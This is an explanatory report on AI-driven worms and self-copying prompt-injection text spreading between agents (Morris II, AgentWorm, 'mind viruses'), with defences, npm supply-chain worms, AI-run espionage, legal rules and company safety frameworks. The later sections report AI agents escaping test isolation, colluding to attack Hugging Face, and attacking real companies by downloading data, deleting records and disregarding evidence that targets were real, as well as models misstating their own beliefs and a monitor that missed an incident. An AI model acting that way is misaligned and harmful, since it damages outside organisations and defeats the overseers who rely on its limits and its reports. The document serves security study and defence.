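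Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote the main study of Mirai, argues in Engadget that a worm that works on many kinds of device isn't new, since Mirai already did. But he says someone had to adapt Mirai by hand for each new type of chip, and AI might automate that work, although he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way". He expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders without producing new kinds of attack.

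Bailey also thinks a real AI botnet, meaning a network of hijacked machines, would probably install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, rather than copy a whole model to every device. Guan and colleagues designed their worm in much this way. Machines without a GPU ran only the agent software and sent their queries to machines that had one. This still counts as a worm because the agent copies itself, but defenders could start with the obvious step of cutting off the few machines with GPUs. The rest would then have no model to direct them, at least until the worm found another machine with a GPU.

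The Toronto worm wrote a different attack for each target without changing its model. Bailey therefore goes too far when he says that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its behaviour, as some classical worms can.

He argues that even a capable agent will struggle against well-secured devices, so he gives owners the familiar advice to install patches, isolate devices from one another and choose good passwords. Guan and colleagues likewise recommend dividing networks into small sections and checking every request for access. They also recommend that defenders use the same kind of AI agent to find their own vulnerabilities before attackers do.

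### A forecast for the end of 2026

In its post, as quoted by Digital Trends, Anthropic predicts that small models will match GLM-5.2's capability level "by the end of this year" if they keep improving as fast as they have in the past. It adds that small models that spread by carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". The Straits Times shortens this to autonomous replication by the end of 2026, which is a stronger claim. The Dispute Index notes that Anthropic calls its timing a rough estimate.

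None of the small models in the study could complete the cycle, even with the port left open. Anthropic made the forecast eleven weeks before its deadline. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already suggested in September that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

Outside experts are more cautious about the timing than about the scenario itself. Canal told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, though he acknowledged that Anthropic may know more than he does about where research is heading. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), thinks the scenario is worth considering but warns against treating it as a prediction. Ji says the chance of it happening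 is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

In under a year, Claude went from rarely finishing Air and colleagues' test to usually finishing it, which gives some reason to take the trend seriously. But a small model could meet Anthropic's forecast by matching what GLM-5.2 did on simulated devices with an open port. It would still have to break into real devices and run on hardware as slow as a television box.

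## Self-copying text that spreads between AI agents

A worm can also consist only of text. Such a worm spreads among AI assistants that people have already installed, using them as hosts, whereas the worms in the laboratory tests used a language model to break into machines.

This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Someone who puts instructions into an email or a web page may therefore get an assistant to obey them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It becomes a worm when the text also gets the assistant to pass it on:

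1. An assistant reads a message containing the text.
2. It follows the instructions, which may include something harmful.
3. It puts the same text into a message or file of its own.
4. Another assistant reads that message or file, and the cycle repeats.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) introduced the best-known early example of self-copying text in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, naming it Morris II after the worm of 1988. They tested it on an email assistant they had built. When a user asked for a draft, the assistant searched the user's stored emails for relevant ones and gave them to the model. If one contained the worm, the model could copy it into the draft, along with private information from the other emails. The recipient's assistant would then store the infected email.

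The researchers used 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. They planted the worm in each employee's email store and requested 3,000 texts, split equally among replies, expanded drafts and new emails written from a subject line. When the model received 20 stored emails with each request, about one in five replies and expanded drafts leaked information and carried a complete copy of the worm. New emails did so less often. At that rate, a person who sent 50 replies a week would pass the worm on about ten times if every recipient used the same kind of assistant.

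The worm also kept working after repeated copying. In a test of 20 successive hops, more than 90 per cent of copies worked up to the 11th hop, and between 40 and 80 per cent worked at the 20th. But the model was given the infected email at every hop, so the test does not account for the chance that the assistant never selects it.

Cohen and colleagues call Morris II "zero-click", but in their set-up a user still asked for each draft and sent it. The copied text and the leaked information were both visible, so anyone who read the draft could have noticed them. Morris II is therefore a borderline case of a worm, similar to Melissa.

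### AgentWorm

AI agents can run commands and send messages by themselves. In *AgentWorm* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues attacked agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations. They first circulated the work in March 2026 under the name ClawWorm.

An OpenClaw agent reads a set of text files at the start of every session, and some of them tell it how to behave. The worm gets the agent to copy its text into one of these files. The agent then carries out the payload whenever it restarts and passes the text to other agents it meets in chat channels. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if all three stages worked.

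The experiment consisted of 2,250 trials on an isolated test system, using five models, three payloads and three routes of infection. The infected agent could try to infect each target up to three times, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success after up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
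| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |
| **Average** | **46%** | **63%** |

The usual figure for AgentWorm is 63 per cent, but the first column may be closer to what would happen if the target's owner or others in the channel interrupted the conversation.

The success rate also varied by route, from 82 per cent when the text arrived in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace to 55 per cent by direct message and 51 per cent through a link to a web page. However, Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed add-ons among the scripted parts of the test, so the 82 per cent may not reflect the difficulty of persuading an agent to install one.

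In a separate test of 90 chains, each capped at five hops, the average length was 4.8 hops for add-ons, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. Direct messages did worse because each model reworded the text, which gradually became vaguer and less commanding. Web pages and add-ons stayed the same at every hop, but defenders could stop new infections by that route by taking down the page or add-on.

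Rewording doesn't always weaken a worm. In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL tested what they called "mind viruses". Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that they passed four harmful instructions through chains of 20 agents and deleted everything between steps except one personality file. All four reached the end, and some had changed into versions that infected new agents better than the originals, perhaps because a version that stopped persuading agents would not have got that far. Rewording could also remove any limit that an author wrote into such a text.

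### From one platform to another

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang reported that self-copying text spread between different platforms. They tested three open-source platforms, which they did not name because the maintainers were still working on fixes. They wrote a program that searched the platforms' source code and found 31 places where an agent could save text that a model would later read.

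On each platform, a single message started a chain that infected three agents. Another three-agent chain crossed from one platform to another through a shared chat channel. No one had to do anything after the first message, because the agents automatically checked a file of pending tasks at regular intervals, and the worm had written itself into that file.

These results show that such spread is possible, but give little evidence of how reliable it is. Zha and Wang report 100 per cent success with both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without saying how many trials they ran. They also claim that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if the agents woke often enough, but give no timings.

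AgentWorm was less successful on a second platform, Hermes Agent, where a security scanner blocked the original payloads every time. After the researchers adapted them, the attack worked in 57 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 91 per cent for the same model and route on OpenClaw.

Spread between platforms can sustain an outbreak that would die out on either platform alone. Suppose each infected agent, before somebody cleans it, infects an average of 0.7 agents on its own platform and 0.4 on the other. The worm would die out if confined to one platform, but with both, each infection causes 1.1 more and the outbreak grows. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a similar invented example, in which the combined figure is 1.092 and falls to 0.381 once defenders isolate the agents and stop them from keeping the text.

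### The flaw, the shared software and the patch

| | Classical worm | Self-copying text |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | A software flaw or careless setting | An agent that obeys text from strangers and can save it or pass it on |
| **Shared software** | An operating system or server program | An agent platform, its add-ons and the model underneath |
| **Patch** | An update that removes the flaw | No full equivalent, though settings, filters and training can help |

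Self-copying text can spread without a programming error. Every step uses abilities that the owner gave the agent on purpose, such as reading messages and updating its own notes. A developer can't simply remove these abilities, because they make the agent useful.

Agents on a common platform form a large vulnerable population because they load the same kinds of files, trust them in the same way and draw add-ons from the same marketplace. OpenClaw has 40,000 installations, fewer than the 75,000 machines Slammer infected, but as in other software monocultures, an attacker who finds wording that works on one agent can expect it to work on many others. Running different models on the same platform offers only partial protection, because attacks succeeded 40 per cent of the time against even the most resistant model in the AgentWorm trials.

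However, not every installation is reachable. Zha and Wang point out that the designers of personal agents assumed one trusted user. The risk grows when owners add them to group channels, where the agents read messages from strangers and other agents.

Zhang and colleagues project how an infection might spread among 40,000 agents by multiplying the success rate by the number of other agents each one meets per round of interaction, which they assume is five. With the weakest model, each infected agent would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others in the first round, and infections would approach their peak after seven or eight rounds. With the strongest model, each infected agent would infect two others in the first round.

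Nobody has measured how many agents a typical agent meets, or how quickly owners clean up infections. In the same projection, if the worm has the average success rate and owners clean half the infected agents each round, it dies out when each agent meets one other per round but persists when each meets two. A round has no fixed length, so the projection doesn't predict how many hours or days an outbreak would take.

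### Defences

Cohen and colleagues built a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for copying by comparing each draft with the emails the model had just read, and warns the user if they are too similar. It caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on about one ordinary email in 66. At that rate, if one email in 10,000 carried a worm, users would see about 150 false alarms for every real worm detected. The researchers didn't test the filter against an attacker trying to evade it, and a worm that rewords itself, as AgentWorm's direct messages did, would be harder to match.

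Owners can also write a warning into the agent's instructions, but the two studies that tested this got different results. The strongest warning in the AgentWorm tests, which told agents not to change their own files just because a stranger asked, reduced the attack's success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent. In the "mind virus" study, a one-paragraph warning almost stopped the spread. The researchers tried more than 150 variants over 15 rounds to get past it with Claude Haiku 4.5, and none infected more than one agent in the chain.

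The difference may come from the wording of the warnings or from the models, since the AgentWorm warning tests included no Claude model. A model's behaviour in one set-up is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. According to Xakep, GPT-5.4 ignored one of the "mind viruses" while working on code with other agents, but was as vulnerable as Haiku in the chain test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the text in its own file, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to.

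Restrictions outside the model are more dependable. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that keeps an agent's changes in a temporary copy of its files and discards them after the session. The sandbox stopped AgentWorm in every trial because the worm's text never reached the permanent files. Blocking dangerous commands stopped the payload, but 70 per cent of agents still passed the worm on.

Few owners seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw settings files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on. But only 14 of the files they collected came from active installations, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

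#### Blocking the whole sequence

Zha and Wang propose a more elaborate defence called RTW-A. The software around the model labels text from outside as untrusted and keeps the label when an agent saves the text. For every file *f*, it aims to prevent this sequence:

untrusted text enters *f* at time t₁ → the model reads *f* at t₂ → the model takes a high-risk action at t₃, where t₁ < t₂ < t₃

High-risk actions include running commands, messaging other agents and changing trusted memory. The software interrupts the sequence at different points:

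- **Core instructions:** the agent cannot change these files while it is running.
- **Ordinary files:** the model cannot read a file containing untrusted text while it is able to take high-risk actions.
- **Long-term memory:** only short entries in a fixed format get in, and the software decides which ones, not the model.
- **Messages and web pages:** the model can read them, but then loses its high-risk powers until a reset, an outside check or a person's approval.

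Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. But the proof assumes that the software detects every read and action and never loses a label, and achieving this is most of the difficulty. It also assumes that the software refuses every high-risk action after the model has read untrusted text. The design, however, lets a person approve such actions, so someone who approved all of them would let the worm through.

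They tested RTW-A on one of the three platforms, where it blocked all of their own attacks. They say that ordinary work continued undisturbed but give no figures. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rules, which treat every email from outside as untrusted, so an email assistant would need approval for each reply.

#### Changing the model

Unlike the makers of classical software, a company that hosts a model can replace it for all its users at once, without waiting for each of them to install a patch. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI's internal attack-finding system, GPT-Red, discovered self-copying text that spread through simulated agents' emails and files, and that OpenAI plans to train future models against this kind of copying. But a better model wouldn't delete copies already saved in mailboxes, memory files or add-ons,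 and a less resistant model might read them later.

### No confirmed outbreak

Self-copying text appears to have caused no confirmed outbreak on live systems by the end of September 2026. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a survey from January 2026, covers 36 cases of attacks through prompts and classes three as AI worms. It describes one of the three, AgentHopper, as a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

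The closest thing to a live case is a demonstration in Microsoft Copilot for Word. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document, and Copilot copied them into new documents whenever someone used it as a source. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days without a fix, but withheld the text of the instructions. The demonstration shows that a widely used product can copy such text, though each new infection still requires a person to choose an infected document as a source.

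The other tests can't show how far a worm would spread in ordinary use. The researchers controlled the agents, infected the first one themselves and kept out most of the other messages a real agent would read. Zhang and colleagues expect a live worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often, because people may notice odd requests, some owners change the default settings, and chat services may cut or filter messages. But an attacker could improve on their fixed wording. The "mind virus" researchers call the risk real but currently limited, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents*.

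Cohen and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2024, forecasting that such worms would appear in real products "in the next few years" and do significant harm, according to MediaPost. That period isn't over, and a small outbreak could already have gone unnoticed because self-copying text travels in private emails and chats, where outsiders can't count it.

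## Self-spreading malware and AI-run attacks seen in 2025 and 2026

The worms that spread widely in 2025 and 2026 show how far self-copying code can still travel, but they did not use a language model to choose their attacks. In the same period, AI agents broke into real organisations, which shows how much of an attack an AI system can carry out without help. As far as anyone has reported, these agents did not copy themselves to their victims' machines.

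### A worm that published under its victims' names

Shai-Hulud spread in September 2025 through npm, the world's largest registry of JavaScript packages. A package is a piece of reusable code. Most programs depend on many packages, which depend on others in turn, and developers rarely read all this code before installing it. They trust the people who publish it, and the worm took advantage of that trust. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how it worked:

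1. On a computer where it was running, the worm searched for credentials, including access tokens for GitHub and keys for cloud services.
2. It sent these to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud.
3. It logged in to npm as the computer's owner, added itself to that developer's other packages and published them as new versions.

The worm started running on the next computer when somebody installed one of those versions. Shai-Hulud still counts as a worm because people played only an incidental part in its spread.

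Shai-Hulud used valid credentials and did not need a flaw in npm's software. Developers could not shut it out with a patch and had to replace the credentials.

GitHub, which owns npm, learned of the worm on 14 September. It says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. It adds that the worm could otherwise have led to "an endless stream of attacks". GitHub has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because every new infected version had to pass through the company's registry, a central point of control that nobody had over Slammer.

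The size of the outbreak is uncertain because official counts differ. On the day CISA reported over 500 infected packages, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180. The larger figure probably counts infected versions, since one package can have several. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, a news summary, gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, but neither CISA nor GitHub describes its own figure as a count of versions.

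Neither source gives the number of companies the worm reached. Cyber Daily's *GitHub to address npm supply chain* (2025) reports that it reached the security firm CrowdStrike, which acted quickly and found no further compromise.

### The successors of 2026

New versions of the worm kept appearing. UltraViolet Cyber's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an attack on 11 May in which a group called TeamPCP infected 42 packages from the TanStack project with a variant named Mini Shai-Hulud. As with NotPetya, the malicious software came from a legitimate source. The group had hijacked the project's own publishing system, so all 84 malicious versions carried valid certificates of origin.

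ChainDrop, in August, was the largest of these outbreaks. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages from unrelated publishers and thinks the attackers began with stolen credentials. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a count by the security company Aikido that is three times as high.

The install figure in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) measures the packages' ordinary traffic, an average of 2.8 million installs an hour, and not the number of infections. Automated systems install the same package repeatedly, and many projects stay on an older version until someone chooses to update.

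ChainDrop stopped running on computers set to Russian, much as the first version of Conficker avoided Ukrainian ones. In some cases it tried to install a component that monitored a stolen GitHub token and ran destructive code if the owner cancelled the token. Cancelling stolen credentials is the obvious way to stop such a worm, but here it could trigger the damage. Microsoft advises replacing credentials from a clean computer.

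Defenders found a related attack in October much sooner. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected an infected package from the software company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after its release. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, which would mean about 13 downloads in that time. According to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*, another worm found that month had been active for much longer, with traces going back to July, and had compromised 42 repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners.

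GitHub made several changes in 2026 that interrupt the cycle at different points:

- **Publishing:** since May, developers can require a second approval before a new version becomes public. A stolen token is then not enough, but the developer has to switch this on.
- **Installing:** version 12 of the npm program, announced in June, no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user approves them.
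- **Updating:** since July, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, waits until a version is three days old before suggesting it. Urgent security fixes are exempt.

The three-day wait helps only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime. It would have been more than enough for the Tensorlake package, but it would not have helped against a worm that went unnoticed for three months.

Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that in a November campaign that did not use a worm, an attacker used 4,837 stolen accounts to test access to 61,764 repositories, or about 13 per account. More than 10,000 of the tests were in repositories that the account's owner could change but did not own. The attacker's program ran and stole secrets in more than 1,800 repositories. A worm that gained the same access from each victim would have many repositories to spread to.

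### Two million television boxes

The Kimwolf botnet gives an idea of how many badly secured household devices a future worm might find. It infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand Android television boxes, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*. That is about 27 times as many machines as researchers counted for Slammer.

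The news site CyberScoop reports that Kimwolf grew quickly once its operators learned to abuse residential proxies, which route customers' internet traffic through devices in other people's homes. The proxies let the operators control devices on home networks, which a scan of the public internet would largely have missed.

The count of infected devices is rough. Akamai, an internet company that helped disrupt Kimwolf, estimates that Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru, together had between 1 million and 4 million devices. The count can also understate or overstate how many devices are vulnerable, because Kimwolf may not have reached every device it could have infected, and a different worm might not be able to infect the same ones.

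KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that American, Canadian and German authorities seized the infrastructure of Kimwolf and three other botnets in March 2026, and that Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in Ottawa in May. The four botnets had together hijacked more than three million devices. The seizure and arrest were possible because Kimwolf had central servers and, it seems, one main operator. They do not make television boxes more secure, and a worm that needed no central servers would be harder to stop this way.

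### Espionage with most of the work automated

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. Claude's output sometimes included credentials that did not work, so someone still had to check it.

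The percentage is easy to over-interpret because it is a share of the tasks in an attack, regardless of their importance. Choosing the target may take a person only a few minutes, but it determines the rest of the attack.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage operation that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Among other things, the attackers stole the development software for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

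Anthropic says the attackers used AI at every stage in this case, but gives no percentage. The AI researched targets, set up deceptive websites, ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Across the cases in the report, people still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. The Russian-speaking operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions for the automated work.

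The attackers also had agents test their malware against security products and rewrite it until none detected it. Content filtering is much less useful against malware rewritten this way. Anthropic says a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get around detection faster than defenders can update it.

Criminals have automated their attacks at least as much as spies have. Anthropic reports that attackers linked to the ShinyHunters group extracted more than 2,100 access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and that AI agents did "nearly all of the work". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated search found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

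None of these operations was a worm. The agents worked for particular attackers through Anthropic's service, and Anthropic could cut them off once it noticed them, though that can take time. One attacker spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to early press accounts, they were apparently looking for the test answers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

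OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Each model was supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Each was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

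Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

The third model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

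This incident came closer to a worm than any of the others. Like Shai-Hulud, the model spread its code through a public registry and used what it stole to extend the attack. But the package did not publish new copies of itself, so the number of affected systems stayed at 15 after PyPI removed it.

### Where these cases went beyond intention

| Case | Copied itself | AI chose the steps | Beyond intention |
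|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud and its successors | Yes | No | No clear sign |
| The two espionage campaigns | No | Mostly | No clear sign |
| Anthropic's tests | No | Yes | In place and effect |
| OpenAI's test | Not reported | Yes | In place and effect |

Judging by their victims' losses, the attackers behind the espionage campaigns got roughly what they wanted. It is unclear whether Shai-Hulud spread further or faster than its creators planned, because there is too little evidence of what they expected.

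The people running the tests, by contrast, wanted no effect on outside systems. Anthropic's models affected them anyway, though not unusually fast, since each run involved a single agent and took about 10 to 34 hours. In OpenAI's case, the attack seems to have reached its scale because agents that were already running joined in, rather than because a program copied itself.

Anthropic's tests relied on the assumption that isolation would limit where the models could go, and the models' instructions did not say which systems were off limits. When a misconfiguration caused the isolation to fail, the only remaining limit was whatever restraint the model showed.

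### No confirmed AI-driven worm

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an AI-driven worm outside a laboratory. In October, Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told the news agency AFP that the biggest current threat was people using AI to improve their attacks, rather than AI systems acting alone. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that an AI worm like his can copy itself once running, but a person has to launch it.

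ChainDrop used AI coding tools only as another way to start. It planted files in the tools' settings, and the worm could start again when a developer later opened the project in one of them. No language model chose its targets or wrote its attacks.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that none occurred in the last months of 2026 than in earlier months. Researchers took about three months to find one of October's npm worms, and an AI-driven worm that wrote a different attack for each machine could look like several unrelated break-ins.

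### How far to trust companies' accounts of themselves

Outsiders can check much of the evidence about package worms because the packages were public and several security companies examined them and publicly disagreed over the count. Evidence about AI agents comes largely from the companies that make the agents and hold the records.

Anthropic's account of its test incidents is credible on the basic facts, because they embarrass the company and might otherwise have stayed hidden. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, as CyberScoop reported. Its explanation of *why* the models behaved as they did was much less reliable. Anthropic later published a longer assessment that changed the picture considerably:

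| Subject | Account of 30 July | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four, the earliest in January 2026 |
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database | Also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Believed it was in a simulation | Disregarded strong evidence that it was not |
| Research model | Stopped when it realised the target was real | Did stop, but carried on in most reruns |
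| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure | Also biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |

In July, Anthropic largely accepted what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said.

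Anthropic found the fourth incident in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This result is only partly reassuring, because Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records that the first stage had flagged. In a separate test, Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify nothing as real. The large search did find that incident again, so it did not fail in the same way, but an outside check would be more useful than another internal one. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks.

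Reports about other people's misuse need a different kind of caution, because a company that publishes them shows it is watching for abuse but also advertises how capable its models are. Critics in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to encourage rules that would hold back smaller rivals. That accusation doesn't make the cases false, and Anthropic shared its findings with authorities and other companies, but readers can't verify a figure such as 80 to 90 per cent.

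The cases don't show how common such attacks are, either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones and that they are not typical. Papernot complains that researchers learn only what AI developers are willing to release, and he wants incident reporting to be mandatory. Mandatory reporting would still miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, because no AI company would have a record of what they did.

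## How law, states and AI companies treat self-spreading tools

Under American criminal law, a worm's author can be guilty even if the worm did far more damage than planned. International law limits what states may do with worms in wartime, but its limits in peacetime are disputed. Two leading AI companies have reduced the role of self-replication in the frameworks they use to decide which models need special safeguards.

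### Guilty of more than he intended

The American rule comes from *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit heard an appeal by Robert Morris, who wrote the Morris worm. A trial court had sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. The law at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or kept others from using it, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access.

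The court accepted that Morris had misjudged how fast the worm would copy itself. It also said he had expected shutdowns to limit the worm, because turning off a computer killed it and people typically did that every week or two. This would have helped only if new copies arrived rarely. If ten copies arrived an hour and one in seven kept running, a machine left on for a week would accumulate 240 copies.

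Morris's mistake was no defence, because the court read the law as requiring intent only for the access, not for the damage. The 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both, but in 1986 Congress put "intentionally" before the access alone. Congress had wanted to protect people who get into someone else's files by accident, and that concern is about access. Morris had some evidence for his reading, including a Senate report that described the offence as intentionally damaging data, but the court gave more weight to the change in wording.

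Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court replied that he had exploited flaws in the mail and user-information programs rather than using the programs as intended, and had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account. Both points apply to almost any worm that breaks in through a vulnerability.

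Congress has since divided the offence into three, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. The maximum sentences below are for a first conviction and come from a manual by the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section, archived in 2009.

| What the person did | What they intended | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sent out a program that caused damage | Intended the damage | 10 years |
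| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Was reckless about the damage | 5 years |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, causing damage and loss | No intent to harm required | 1 year |

The third offence preserves the *Morris* rule with a lighter penalty. An author whose worm spreads further than planned may therefore get a shorter sentence but not an acquittal. Damage doesn't require a destructive payload. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, defines damage to include impairing a system's availability, which the Morris worm did by overloading machines.

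All three offences depend on what a person knew or intended. Someone who releases an AI-driven worm intends it to break into computers, even if the worm selects the targets and methods. It is less clear whether the law covers a company whose AI agent breaks into a stranger's network because of a misconfigured test. Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, so the company might face only a civil claim.

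### When a worm is an unlawful weapon

The law of armed conflict prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this rule binding on all states.

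The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies the rule to malware. The experts consider a program unlawful if a state can aim it at a military network but it will inevitably spread from there and do uncontrollable harm to civilian networks. They don't object to a program like Stuxnet merely because it spreads widely, as long as it damages only the equipment it was meant for.

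NotPetya is much harder to justify than Stuxnet, because it had no known check for specific targets and disabled civilian companies' computers wherever it reached them. If it was part of Russia's conflict with Ukraine, it looks like a clear example of an indiscriminate attack.

However, the rule covers only "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence, and there is no agreement on whether disabling a computer without physically breaking it counts as one. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it did if the repair required replacing physical parts, but they disagreed about cases where reinstalling the operating system was enough. The ICRC takes the broader view that an operation designed to disable a computer is an attack. Maersk recovered from NotPetya largely by reinstalling software on 45,000 PCs, so on the narrowest reading, what NotPetya did to those PCs might not count as an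 attack.

The ICRC also points out that malware usually can't spread unless its developers build in the ability to do so. A state worried about breaking the rule can leave that ability out.

An AI-driven worm would make compliance harder to demonstrate, because its developers could not know in advance which attacks it would write or whether every copy would stay within its limits. Guan and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a state could combine the same abilities with target selection to gain lasting access only to the systems it chose. A language model could in principle recognise a hospital from the files on its computers, but nobody has published a test of how reliably a worm would do this, and a state would need that evidence before releasing one.

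#### Outside armed conflict

The rule on indiscriminate attacks applies only during an armed conflict, and many state cyber operations take place outside one. International law still prohibits the use of force and coercive interference in another state's affairs. States disagree about whether a less serious intrusion is unlawful simply because it violates sovereignty. France and Germany say it can be, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule. If one state released a worm that slowed another's computers without lasting harm, the worm's release could therefore be illegal in the French view but not in the British one.

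UN members have also endorsed a voluntary norm against cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure. The norm requires intent to cause the damage, as Morris argued the American statute did. A state whose worm accidentally reached a foreign hospital could therefore argue that it had not broken the norm.

### Replication in company safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. Air and colleagues trace how Anthropic's policy changed. ASL-3 in the table is a set of stricter protections that Anthropic applies to more dangerous models.

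| Framework | How it treats autonomous replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | A trigger for ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | A "checkpoint" that does not by itself require ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Not among the ASL-3 thresholds |
| OpenAI, first version (2023) | Part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A research category |

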